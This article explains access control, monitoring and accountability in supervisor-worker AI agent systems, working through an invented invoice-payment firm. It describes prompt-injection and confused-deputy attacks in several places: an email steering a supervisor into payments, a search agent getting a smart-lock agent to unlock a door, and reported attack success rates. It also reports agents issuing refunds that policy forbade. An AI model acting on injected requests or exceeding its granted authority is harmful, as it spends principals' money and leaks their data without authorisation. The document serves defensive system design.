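# Accountability and monitoring in supervisor–worker agent systems with unequal access

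## How a supervisor and its workers share out tools and authority

In a supervisor–worker system, one AI agent (the supervisor) splits a task into parts, assigns them to other agents (the workers) and assembles what they return. The workers usually hold different tools. For example, one can read a mailbox, and another can write to a calendar or move money. The arrangement is older than language models. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) gives the Contract Net Protocol of 1980 as the classic case, in which a manager program announces a task, collects bids from contractor programs and awards the work to the best bidder. In the manager–worker pattern that many industrial systems follow, the designer fixes each worker's role in advance rather than having workers bid.

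Outside programming, businesses have so far built few such systems out of language models. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. They found that organisations ran several agents but rarely connected them by design, with coding tools the main exception.

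### From the user's request to the workers and back

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Because the model only produces text, it uses a tool by outputting a tool call, a short structured message that names the tool and supplies its arguments, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email. The software, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Everything an agent does to the world passes through the harness, so the builder can program the harness to refuse certain calls.

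A permission is a rule, enforced by software outside the model, that lets an agent use a given tool on a given resource. For example, it may let an agent read the ledger but not write to it. A handoff is the message or data that one agent passes to another when work moves between them. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agents act.

*Build a personal assistant with subagents*, a tutorial from LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, gives a small example of the pattern. A calendar worker has two tools, one that looks up free slots and one that creates events, and an email worker has one tool, which sends mail. The supervisor has none of these tools. Its own two tools, "schedule_event" and "manage_email", only start the corresponding worker with a request in plain English.

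In the tutorial's example, a user asks for a one-hour meeting with the design team next Tuesday at 2pm and an email reminding the team to review some mockups. The supervisor's model outputs two calls, one per worker, each with a sentence describing that worker's task. By default, the worker receives only this sentence, in the position where a chat model expects its user's message. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a security paper, includes in its definition of such systems that each worker treats the agent that called it as its user. The calendar worker turns "next Tuesday at 2pm" into a date and a time, creates the event and writes a confirmation. The supervisor receives only this confirmation, without the worker's tool calls and intermediate reasoning, on the grounds that it does not need them. It then merges the two workers' confirmations into one reply to the user.

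The tutorial's own transcripts show how much depends on that one sentence. In a simpler run, the user asks for a team standup tomorrow at 9am, and the supervisor asks the calendar worker for a standup "with Alice and Bob", whom the user never mentioned. The worker sees only the supervisor's request, so it can't check it against the user's message, and the final reply reports a standup with Alice and Bob as if the user had asked for one. In another run, the email worker drafts a reminder about Tuesday's scheduled meeting while the calendar entry is still waiting for a person's approval. If the person had rejected the entry and approved the email, the design team would have received a reminder about a meeting that nobody had booked. Such errors are a nuisance with calendars, but they would be more serious if one of the two workers made payments.

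LangChain's partial remedy is to pass the user's original message along with the worker's share of it. Reid and colleagues describe some tightly scoped commercial systems that pass on the whole original context, and they see little room for miscommunication in them. But each worker then sees everything, which defeats part of the purpose of dividing access.

Designs differ in how much the supervisor does between assignments and in which tools it may use itself. In *Mozi*, a drug-discovery system (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the supervisor draws up a minimal plan with a fixed limit on steps, runs one worker at a time, and decides after each result whether to stop, continue or replan. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the main agent can edit files and run commands itself, and its workers inherit most of its tools unless someone narrows the list. One built-in worker, Explore,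 can search a codebase but not change it.

### Limits in the prompt and limits in the software

The calendar worker's prompt in the LangChain tutorial includes an instruction to stop if no suitable slot exists. The model will usually follow it, but if it does not, the event gets created anyway. By contrast, the worker cannot send mail, whatever text it reads, because its tool list contains no mail tool.

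Builders of working systems increasingly insist on enforcing limits on workers' tools in code. Cao and colleagues use what they call hard-coded tool filtering, so that a worker assigned to literature research cannot start an expensive molecular simulation. Their system also has a permissive debugging mode that gives every worker access to every tool, so an auditor would want to know which mode is running. In *From Skills to Talent* (2026), a registry assigns each agent's tools by role and explicit grant before the model begins to reason.

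Filtering the tool list is coarse, however. It can include or exclude a payment tool, but it cannot limit that tool to payments up to £5,000. Such a limit requires an enforcement point, which is software between the agent and the tool that allows or refuses each call without consulting the model. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that works this way. Its "workspace-write" mode lets an agent make controlled edits to a project's files, requires confirmation before broad shell or network actions, and denies destructive commands outright.

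*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet et al., 2026) measures how much difference enforcement makes. Its test agents handled a customer's complaint about an outage under a company policy with a fixed order: open a ticket, offer an extension, offer a credit, and refund up to $500 only if the customer has declined both offers. Every agent could fetch the same policy text. Each set-up had 30 trials, five for each of six models.

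| Set-up | Check on the order of steps | Trials with a premature refund |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the tools | None | 9 of 30 |
| Supervisor with specialist workers | None | 18 of 30 |
| The authors' product, policy text only | None | 5 of 30 |
| One agent with all the tools | Outside the model | 0 of 30 |
| The authors' product | Outside the model | 0 of 30 |

Stettler and colleagues sell the product in question, and they tested against a simulated authorisation layer with made-up data. The zero premature refunds in runs with the check are unsurprising, since the check is code that refuses them. The runs without the check are more informative, because they show how often current models break a written rule that they can look up. The set-up that split the work among specialists issued twice as many premature refunds as the single agent, but the two also differed in their prompts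 and number of model calls, so the split may not be the cause. Stettler and colleagues never ran the supervisor set-up with the check on.

An agent can also use bad judgement within an enforced limit. In another test, a user demanded a $1,200 refund from an agent with a $500 ceiling, and the right response was to escalate and pay nothing. With the ceiling enforced, no refund above $500 went out in 60 trials, but in nine of them the agent paid $500 that nobody had agreed to. The supervisor with its full set of workers did better, handling 57 of 60 trials correctly, but nothing in that set-up would have stopped a $1,200 refund.

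### An invented example: 400 invoices a day

A hypothetical firm processes 400 supplier invoices a day with a supervisor and four workers. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Agent | Can read | Can change or send | Direct effect outside the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | What the workers return | Assignments to workers | None |
| Reader | Supplier mail | Nothing | None |
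| Matcher | Orders and the ledger | Draft ledger entries | None |
| Payer | Its assignment | Payments up to £5,000 | Money leaves the bank |
| Correspondent | Its assignment | Mail to suppliers | Suppliers receive mail |

A clerk asks the supervisor to process the day's invoices. For each one, the supervisor has the reader open the mail and report the supplier, the amount and the order number. The matcher compares these with the order and the ledger and drafts an entry. The payer releases the payment, the correspondent writes to the supplier, and the supervisor reports back to the clerk. The supervisor's only tool is the ability to assign work.

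The workers make 12 tool calls per invoice, and two of those calls, the payment and the outgoing mail, have effects outside the firm. That makes 4,800 calls a day, including 800 with outside effects. If every payment were at the ceiling, £2 million would leave the bank daily without any call breaking a rule.

One in six of the invoice system's calls goes outside, a very high share compared with agents in general. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified about a million tool calls by its customers' agents and judged only 0.8% of the actions irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The comparison is loose because banks can sometimes recall a payment, Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where people can undo most things.

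Suppose the payer releases £4,800 against an invoice for £480. Three safeguards are relevant here, and people often confuse them. Access control blocks actions that aren't permitted. The enforcement point in front of the bank would have blocked a payment of £5,001, but it allows one of £4,800. Monitoring means that software or a person records or checks activity. A monitoring point, the place in the system where this happens, might compare each payment with its order and catch the discrepancy. Accountability means that the payer has an owner, a named person who must explain the payment, get the money back and decide what changes. Reid and colleagues want every agent to have an accountable party, who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it.

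A firm can have any of these without the others. It can keep perfect logs that nobody reads, set a £5,000 ceiling that nobody has reviewed since the first week, or name an owner who has no records to work from.

### Why unequal access makes this harder

Even if all four workers had the same tools, the firm would need people to hold accountable and some form of monitoring. Dividing the tools is good practice, but it complicates both accountability and monitoring for three reasons.

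The worker that requests an action may lack the authority to take it. The reader reports on a supplier's email, the supervisor writes an instruction based on that report, and the payer carries it out. Neither the supplier nor the reader can release a payment, yet the supplier's words help shape a call that only the payer can make. The enforcement point detects nothing wrong, because the right worker is using the right tool for a permitted sum. Reid and colleagues note that receiving agents tend to treat upstream requests as authorized. Security engineers call an agent in the payer's position a confused deputy, meaning one that uses its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. A list of each worker's permissions therefore understates what each worker can bring about, and if a bad payment starts with the reader, it is unclear whether the reader's owner or the payer's owner should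 answer for it.

The same mistake also does different harm in different workers. If the reader misplaces the digit in the earlier example, a wrong number sits in a message, and the matcher may well catch it against the order. If the matcher makes the error, it spoils a draft entry that a clerk can delete. If the payer makes it, £4,320 too much leaves the bank, well under the ceiling, and if the correspondent makes it, a supplier holds a letter from the firm confirming the wrong sum. An error rate that is acceptable in the reader may therefore be unacceptable in the payer, even if both run on the same model. A reviewer who sampled the day's 4,800 calls evenly would spend five-sixths of the effort on calls that act only inside the firm. Ignoring those calls would also be a mistake, because a wrong payment may well have begun as a misread line of mail.

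Finally, no single record shows the whole run. The reader's record contains the mail but not the payment. The payer's contains an instruction and a payment that matches it exactly, so an auditor who opens only that record will find nothing wrong. In the LangChain pattern, the supervisor's record has the assignments and the workers' final messages but none of their tool calls. Claude Code is similar in that, according to Anthropic, a worker does its task in its own context and returns only a summary. Reid and colleagues list "no single record holding the whole picture" among their risk factors.

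Attribution means establishing which agent and step caused an outcome and which principal authorised it. It therefore needs a trace, which is the ordered record of every agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls in one run. In LangChain's tutorial, developers can send runs to a separate tracing service and inspect the prompt and response of each model call, including the workers' calls, but they have to switch tracing on.

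## Deciding which worker gets which access

The tools a builder gives a worker largely determine how much harm it can do and how many records an auditor must open afterwards. The builder can choose these tools in five steps. The first is to list the actions the task needs, and the second is to rate each action by the harm it could do and how easily someone could undo it. The builder then marks the workers that read untrusted material and gives every worker the smallest set of permissions it needs for its part. The last step is to check the result for permissions that are dangerous only when combined.

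### Two rules from 1975

The procedure is based on two principles, least privilege and separation of duties. Saltzer and Schroeder set out both in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975, when many users had begun to share one computer.

Least privilege means that every program and user works with only the privileges the job requires. In an airline example from the same paper, a reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but only the boarding agent can print the full passenger list. The clerk can't produce that list, so police who want it have to go to a manager with the authority to decide whether to release it.

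Separation of duties means that a dangerous action requires two parties. Saltzer and Schroeder called it separation of privilege and compared it to a lock with two keys. Their passage, reprinted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005), credits R. Needham with the observation in 1973. If different people, organisations or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock.

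The 1975 paper also recommends that a program start with no access and gain it only by explicit grant. Microsoft now gives the same advice to people who build agents. Agents add a new reason for caution because, unlike an ordinary program that follows its code, an agent chooses its next call based on all the text it receives, including text written by strangers. The builder therefore has to consider everything a worker could do with its tools, however narrow its instructions are.

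### Listing the actions and rating them

The list should come from the task, because tools often do more than the task needs. A typical mail tool can open, forward and delete messages, and a builder who starts from the tool ends up granting all three. The list for the invented invoice firm follows.

| Action | Harm if it goes wrong | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open a supplier's email | None by itself | Nothing to undo |
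| Look up an order or a ledger entry | None while the data stays inside | Nothing to undo |
| Draft a ledger entry | A clerk finds a wrong draft | Yes, by deleting it |
| Release a payment | Up to £5,000 lost | Sometimes, if the bank recalls it |
| Write to a supplier | A false promise or leaked data | No |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Later payments go to the wrong account | Only for payments not yet made |

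Processing invoices doesn't require the last of these actions, so no worker gets it. A clerk updates the register of suppliers by hand.

Harm can also mean wasted money or time. Cao and colleagues sort the tools in Mozi, the drug-discovery system, into those that read, compute or write. Looking up a protein in a database costs almost nothing, while a docking simulation, which estimates how well a molecule fits a protein, can tie up expensive machines. Partly for this reason, Mozi's strict mode, the setting for production use, filters tools by role.

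The effect of this restriction on Mozi's results is unknown. With the larger of two models, Mozi got 33 of 54 classification tasks right, while a rival system, Biomni, got 20. But the two systems differ in much more than tool filtering, and Cao and colleagues caution that the totals reflect the model's own knowledge as well as the quality of the tools and the coordination. They also report that their computation worker had great difficulty choosing a tool from a very large registry. If that holds in other systems, short tool lists may help a worker do its job as well as limit the harm it can do.

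### Marking who reads untrusted material

Untrusted material is anything that someone outside the firm could have written or altered. The reader opens suppliers' mail, so it gets the mark. The other workers are harder to classify because they work from the reader's reports.

Microsoft describes a strict way of handling this, called information-flow control. Software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted when it enters the system, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. In the invoice system, the reader's report would be labeled untrusted, and so would the supervisor's instructions and the payer's assignment. The labels are accurate, since a supplier's email does influence every agent, but because they mark every agent as untrusted, they don't help the builder decide which one may hold the payment tool.

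It also helps to ask whether a worker reads the outsider's own words or only values that software has checked. The reader sees whatever the supplier chose to write. If the payer receives only a supplier number, an order number and an amount, those values may be wrong, but they can't contain an instruction.

### The permission table

Microsoft's July 2026 advice on permissions for agents recommends building roles around small units of work, such as "Create a draft ticket", rather than around teams or the organisation chart. Reading and writing should go to different roles or tools. Deleting, exporting and changing privileges should each require an extra approval when the agent attempts them. The builder should also limit every permission by resource, data and operation, so that "access to mail" becomes, for example, opening messages in the invoice mailbox.

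For the invented firm, that gives the following table. The last three columns count direct access only.

| Agent | Tools | Limits enforced in software | Reads outsiders' mail | Reads private records | Sends things out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Assign work | Four named workers | No | No | No |
| Reader | Open mail | Invoice mailbox only, no deleting or forwarding | Yes | No | No |
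| Matcher | Look up orders and ledger, draft entries | Cannot finalise an entry | No | Yes | No |
| Payer | Release payments | £5,000 each, to accounts on the register | No | No | Money |
| Correspondent | Send mail | Addresses on the register | No | No | Mail |
| One agent instead of five | All of these except assigning work | The same limits | Yes | Yes | Money and mail |

The single agent in the bottom row has the same £5,000 ceiling and the same list of addresses, so any one bad payment costs no more than before. But one agent now has access to suppliers' emails, the ledger and the mail tool. Suppose it wrongly treats a line in an email as an instruction and sends one supplier another supplier's prices. It was allowed to open the email, read the ledger and write to a registered supplier, and nothing checked whether it should send that data to that supplier.

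With the work split, the reader can still misread the same line, but it has no access to the ledger and can't send mail. The prices would leave the firm only if the reader passed the request on, the supervisor asked the matcher for records that the invoice doesn't need, and the correspondent sent them. If each of those three agents complies with a bad request one time in ten, the chain leaks one time in 1,000, while the single agent with the same error rate leaks one time in ten. The figure for the chain assumes that the agents err independently, which is doubtful if they all run on the same model. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that teams built on one model more often failed to recover from an error, and they suspect shared blind spots. The chain's true leak rate is probably between one in 1,000 and one in ten.

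Web browsers follow a similar rule. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes it as the "Rule of 2", under which a component may combine at most two of these three: untrusted data, an unsafe implementation and high privilege. A language model arguably always counts as an unsafe implementation, since any text it reads can affect what it does next. If so, an agent that takes in untrusted data should not have high privileges.

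Kim and colleagues built a system in which a trusted agent does the privileged work and an agent with few privileges processes untrusted data. The trusted agent receives an identifier in place of the untrusted text, so it can refer to the text without reading it. Software also checks for untrusted data flowing into privileged actions. On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack, no attack succeeded, and the system's score for getting work done securely rose from 27.84% to 55.67%. Kim and colleagues tested the split, the identifiers and the checks together, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the split. The system also still failed to complete a good deal of the work securely.

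### Looking for dangerous combinations

A person can check the 15 pairs among six tools by hand, but fifty tools make 1,225 pairs. With a long list, it is easier to give each tool the three marks from the table (reads outsiders' text, reads private records, sends things out) and look for any agent whose tools together have all three. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk when reviewed separately, but together they let the agent take a chain of actions that nobody authorised as a whole.

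Those marks don't catch every bad pair of permissions. An agent that could both change a supplier's bank details and pay that supplier could do serious damage without an outsider's help, as could one that both drafts and finalises ledger entries. Separation of duties is meant to split up such pairs.

Giving two jobs to two agents does not by itself create two keys. In the table, the matcher drafts the entry and the payer pays, but the payer can release money even if the matcher has done nothing. To create a second key, the firm would have to program the enforcement point in front of the bank to refuse any payment without a draft entry for the same order and amount. Even then, if the matcher copied a wrong amount from the reader without checking it against the order, the draft entry and the payment would contain the same error.

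The table also leaves out any access that a worker gains through another worker, and it goes out of date. In one of Microsoft's examples, a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because it's quick. The team then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants wider access than intended instead of redesigning the role. When a worker's job changes, the builder should go through all five steps again.

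### Whether the supervisor should hold tools

Builders have gone both ways on this: LangChain's supervisor can't act itself, and Claude Code's main agent can.

One argument against giving the supervisor tools is that every worker reports to it, so an outsider's words can reach it through any worker that handles them. It can also already direct all the other workers. If the invoice supervisor had payment and mail tools as well, it would be close to the single agent in the table, with four helpers. It could also bypass the division of labour, because nothing outside its prompt would stop it from making payments itself instead of sending them through the payer.

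*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) makes a related argument from organisation design. Its supervising agents see widely but can change very little, so they can flag a problem but can't rewrite the work they are inspecting. Unlike in the invoice example, ordinary software assigns the tasks, and Zhu has tried the design only in small tests. Still, the same concern applies to both designs, because an agent that receives messages from everyone is a poor choice to hold the power to act.

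But sending every action through a worker is slow and makes the supervisor depend on workers' reports. Starting a worker to fix one typo takes two handoffs. If the worker that makes payments reports that a payment went through, a supervisor without tools cannot check. In a programming project, where people can undo most edits, these drawbacks may well outweigh the risk of giving the supervisor direct access.

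For the invoice firm, a read-only tool would meet most of the second objection. The supervisor could look up an invoice number and get back "paid" or "not paid". This would give it the fact it most needs, with no power to act and almost no private data. The tools that move money or send mail should stay with the workers, because the supervisor reads reports based on strangers' emails.

A supervisor without tools still has a great deal of influence because the workers do what it asks. Microsoft therefore wants the systems that carry out calls to recheck the role and scope of each call, rather than trust that the orchestrator (its word for the supervisor) has already done so.

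### What each split costs

With four workers, each invoice takes four assignments and four answers, so 400 invoices a day require 3,200 handoffs. If one handoff in 1,000 loses or garbles something and nobody notices, about three invoices a day go wrong because of handoffs that a single agent would not need.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known figures on such losses. Its October 2025 version, which covers 1,642 traces, attributes 32.3% of failures to "inter-agent misalignment", 44.2% to system design and 23.5% to poor checking of the result. Misalignment here includes more than bad handoffs. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark built on these failures, describes it as agents not correctly tracking, interpreting or responding to each other's roles, knowledge or intentions.

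The figure doesn't mean that a firm would avoid a third of its failures by using one agent, because a single agent has failures of its own. The figure is also becoming dated, since *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are several generations old. The paper's categories are also incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined failures reported on GitHub, where developers share code and log faults, and found that 63% were of types those categories don't cover.

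More recently, in October 2026, Pitre and colleagues reported coordination errors in 53% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. These percentages count runs with at least one such error, so they aren't comparable with the 32.3%, which is a share of all failures. The agents were also debating a shared question over several rounds, rather than each doing a separate part of a job. In this setting, adding a hierarchy made the groups change their answers less often but did not reduce failures overall, and giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. Letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

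None of these works measures how often a system fails because its builder divided the tools. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies the closest case, in which agents hold information that the others can't see, but it makes claims only about which failures occur, not how often. A builder who wants a failure rate has to count failures in their own system.

### Handoffs as forms

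Much of the loss is preventable. *AgentAsk* (2025) reports an audit of 824 execution logs in which annotators judged each message between agents. Most errors came from agents that did their own work inaccurately or passed on incomplete or unclear information. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists the four resulting error types as data gap, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gap.

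All four could occur in the invoice system. The reader might leave out the order number, which would be a data gap. Referential drift would occur if the supervisor wrote "the March invoice" when the supplier had sent two in March, and the matcher took it to mean the wrong one. Signal corruption would occur if £480 became £4,800. There would be a capability gap if the supervisor asked the correspondent to confirm a bank balance that the correspondent can't see.

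A structured handoff replaces the free-text message with a form whose fields software can check. The reader's form might contain a supplier number, an invoice number, an order number, an amount in pence, a currency and a link to the original email. Software rejects the form if a field is empty, if the supplier isn't on the register or if the order doesn't exist. The payment tool takes the bank account number from the register, and the form has no field for one, so an account number in an email never reaches the bank.

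Mozi uses the same technique between the stages of its drug pipeline, with rules that Cao and colleagues call data contracts. For instance, before a protein structure goes to a simulation, a small program checks the file's format and looks for missing parts of the molecule, which might otherwise waste hours of computing.

Forms handle missing fields and ambiguous references well, and they can block an assignment to a worker that lacks the tool for it. They do little to catch a wrong value in the right format, such as £4,800 entered instead of £480. Cemri and colleagues likewise conclude that communication protocols alone are often insufficient. According to *ToMAS*, agents that exchange messages successfully still often fail to combine what they each know.

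A form also has no room for what its designer didn't foresee. If a supplier writes that half the order will arrive next week, a reader with only six fields has nowhere to record that, and the matcher will see a full invoice against a full order. A free-text notes field would solve this, but it would also pass outsiders' words to the other workers. A yes-or-no field for "something here does not fit the form" is safer. A yes sends the invoice to a clerk, who can follow the link to the email, while the matcher and the payer still have no permission to open it.

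### When one agent or a fixed workflow is better

Dividing the work often isn't worthwhile if the only aim is to get more tasks right. *ToMAS* summarises earlier comparisons as showing that the simpler system generally performs better at equal cost and computing power. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a similar result, in which single agents with the same tools and retrieved text often matched or beat teams at much lower cost. Zhu cites work suggesting that central coordination can help when parts of a task can run in parallel, but that teams on the same budget can do much worse at reasoning where each step depends on the last.

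These comparisons measure only task performance, so a single agent with every tool could score highest in all of them and still send the ledger to a supplier. Access is therefore the stronger reason to split an agent, and the builder should do so only where it keeps dangerous permissions apart. Dividing the matcher into one agent for orders and another for the ledger would add handoffs without separating any such permissions. The choice is less clear for the payer and the correspondent. Neither reads mail or private records, and merging them would save 800 handoffs a day, but the same confused worker could then overpay a supplier and write to confirm the amount.

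The other alternative is a fixed workflow, a program that calls a model at set points in an order the programmer chose. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents from workflows by the loop, which lets an agent change its approach after seeing a result. Mozi uses both agents and workflows. Its supervisor and workers handle open-ended questions. Cao and colleagues found that agents planning freely over a long pipeline drifted and accumulated errors, so they wrote the standard stages of drug discovery as fixed graphs with checks between the steps.

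Most of the invoice job would suit a workflow too, because the invoices go through the same steps. A short program could call the reader, then the matcher, and then release the payment if the two amounts agree. The payer hardly needs a language model if it receives a checked form, and ordinary payment software can't mistake text for an instruction. The firm would still want agents for exceptions such as part deliveries, credit notes and disputed prices. If those make up 40 of the 400 invoices, the supervisor and its workers make 320 handoffs a day instead of 3,200, and a clerk has time to read a much larger share of them.

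## How a worker with little access can act through one with more

An agent with few permissions can do more than those permissions allow if an agent with more permissions acts on its messages. The second agent is called a confused deputy, a term that goes back to an incident with a compiler in the 1970s.

### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a FORTRAN compiler that had permission to write to the system directory it was stored in, because it kept usage statistics there. The compiler also let customers name a file for debugging output. One customer gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

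The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, attribute the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler could write to the customer's files on the customer's behalf and to system files on its own authority, and nothing indicated to the operating system which of the two applied to the debugging file.

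The incident convinced Hardy that computers need capabilities. A capability is a reference to a resource that also carries the right to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have passed the compiler the right to write to a particular file instead of the file's name, and nobody can pass on a right they don't have.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority moves through distributed systems, turns the case into a definition. A confused deputy occurs when four things hold for some action:

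1. The requester lacks permission for the action.
2. The deputy has permission for it.
3. The requester sends the deputy a request.
4. The deputy carries out the action as a consequence of that request.

Taken literally, the definition also covers legitimate actions. The compiler was supposed to write to the statistics file whenever a customer ran it, though customers couldn't write to that file either. Likewise, a supplier can't release a payment from the invoice firm's account, but the payer can, and does so because the supplier sent an invoice. Every correct payment therefore meets all four parts of the definition. A builder can use the definition to find where one party acts with another's authority, but still has to decide which of those actions the deputy received its authority for.

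*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a logged-in user. In its example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access for everyone's salaries. The agent answers using its own access when it should have used the employee's. The paper treats prompt injection as a different failure, in which the instruction comes from a source that never logged in and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, instead classes prompt injection as a type of confused deputy. The two cases need different checks. Software can look up what the employee may see, but with an injected instruction it must first establish that the request came from a source such as an email and not from the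 user.

### When the request arrives as text

Surapani and colleagues list three ways an agent differs from Hardy's compiler. An agent's decision depends on its prompt and can vary between runs. The authority behind the decision is spread across the user, the firm that configured the agents, the agents themselves and the services they call. The harmful request arrives inside an email, a document or a tool's output, whereas the compiler received an explicit command.

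The third difference, which causes the builder most trouble, is that an agent has no single argument to check. Tymshare's programmers could have checked one argument, the name of the debugging file, but a model reads instructions and data as one stream of text. If the payer receives "pay invoice 311, £480" from the supervisor, it can't tell whether the request originated with the clerk, the matcher or a supplier's email. It also can't verify a claim of approval. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) warns that an agent may forward false claims of authority to other agents even when nobody has altered its own instructions.

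*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem between agents in a smart-home scenario. A malicious search agent had no permission to unlock the front door, so it sent a request to the other agents. The smart-lock agent, which had permission, unlocked the door without any check that the homeowner had asked for this. The same thing happened in two other agent frameworks. An ordinary search agent could also set off the chain if the text it retrieved contained such a request. These demonstrations show that the failure occurs, but not how often.

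### The path of one email

Surapani and colleagues describe a similar path for invoices. The table's first two columns follow their account, and the last column gives the missing check.

| Step | What happens | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user asks a supervisor to summarise the invoices in an inbox | Nobody turns the request into a limit that software can enforce, such as "read only" |
| 2 | The supervisor reads a message that contains an outsider's text | Software does not mark the text as an outsider's |
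| 3 | The text asks for a payment or for data | Nothing compares the request with what its source may ask for |
| 4 | The supervisor passes the request to a finance worker | The assignment does not carry the read-only limit, and the worker does not require one |
| 5 | The worker's tool receives a valid credential and acts | The enforcement point checks the credential but not the task |
| 6 | The outside service confirms the caller's identity | The service has no record of who started the request |

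Every agent in this path uses only tools it is permitted to use. The simplest protection would have been the read-only limit missing from step 1. Software that recorded this limit and checked each later call against it would have refused the payment at step 5, regardless of what the email contained or how the supervisor interpreted it.

That works because summarising invoices doesn't require paying them. In the invented firm, the clerk asks the supervisor to process the day's invoices. This task includes payments, so a limit based on the task lets the bad payment through along with the good ones. The firm therefore depends much more on the checks at steps 2 and 3 on where a request came from.

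### How far the reader can reach

An agent's reach is everything it could cause, directly or through other agents. Suppose each enforcement point checks only whether the agent making a call has permission to make it. If the supervisor reads the reader's reports, the reader may be able to cause anything the supervisor can do. If the payer acts on the supervisor's assignments, the same goes for anything the payer can do. Repeating this for every agent that the reader can influence gives:

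reach = the worker's own permissions ∪ the permissions of every agent it can influence

The symbol ∪ means the union, so the result contains every permission that appears in any of the sets.

Now suppose each request carries a reliable record of its origin and the enforcement point checks that too. The payer's call goes through only if both the payer and the agent that originated the request have permission to make it. Through any other agent, a worker can then reach only:

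the worker's own permissions ∩ the other agent's permissions

The symbol ∩ means intersection, here the permissions that both sides share. The worker already holds all of those, so it gains no extra access by working through others.

For the invoice firm's reader, the two rules give very different results.

| Permission | Holder | In the reader's reach with no check on origin | In its reach with the check |
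|---|---|---|---|
| Open mail in the invoice mailbox | Reader | Yes | Yes |
| Assign work | Supervisor | Yes | No |
| Look up orders and the ledger | Matcher | Yes | No |
| Draft ledger entries | Matcher | Yes | No |
| Release payments up to £5,000 | Payer | Yes | No |
| Send mail to registered suppliers | Correspondent | Yes | No |

Without the check, the reader can reach all six permissions and do everything that the single agent with all the tools could have done. Splitting the work made misuse less likely, but the worst case is just as bad. Losses could exceed £2 million a day, because the firm's permissions don't limit the number of payments.

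The check limits the reader to one permission. But if software treats every payment as the reader's request, the firm can't pay any invoice that arrives by mail, because the reader and the payer share no permissions.

The solution is to distinguish who requested the payment from who supplied its details. Suppose clerks are authorised to pay suppliers against open orders. The clerk's instruction to process the day's invoices then authorises the payment, and the enforcement point compares the clerk's permissions with the payer's. The reader supplies only an order number and an amount, which software checks against the order. The reader therefore can't cause a payment without an order. It could still trigger payment for goods that haven't arrived, or delay a payment by misreading the invoice.

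For this to work, the record has to go back to the start of the request. The payer always gets its assignments from the supervisor, so if the enforcement point checks only the last sender, the firm has to let the supervisor request payments. Any email that misleads the supervisor can then lead to a payment. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) therefore makes it a security requirement for such systems that the authority at every hop traces back to a grant by a human. Overlapping permissions also weaken the rule. If someone let the reader answer suppliers directly to save time, the reader and the correspondent would both have permission to send mail, and the check on origin would no longer stop the reader from sending letters through the correspondent.

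Capabilities can enforce much the same limit without looking anything up, because an agent can pass on only the rights it holds. In the work they reviewed, Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies this rule all the way from the user to the tool.

### Why the supervisor is the best target

The invoice supervisor's only tool is the ability to assign work. Under the union rule, it reaches the same six permissions as the reader, because it influences the reader too. It is still a much better target than the reader, because an email that misleads the reader must also get past the supervisor and then the payer. An attack that misleads the supervisor only has to get past the payer, whose job is to do what the supervisor asks.

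The supervisor receives reports from all four workers and writes the final report to the clerk. That report could leave out the payment that went wrong.

Ji and colleagues' tests of IsolateGPT, an earlier security design, roughly indicate the size of the difference. In IsolateGPT, a central model called the hub plans the task and assigns its parts to separate models called spokes, each isolated with one tool. If a spoke tries to use a tool that isn't in the hub's plan, the system flags the attempt. Ji and colleagues placed hostile text in a document store and let either the hub or a spoke retrieve it. The figures are the shares of attack attempts that succeeded.

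| Intended harm | Agent with no defence | Text reaches the hub | Text reaches a spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 49.67% | 51.06% | 3.27% |
| Physical | 80.00% | 54.55% | 4.71% |
| Data security | 58.29% | 42.98% | 5.88% |

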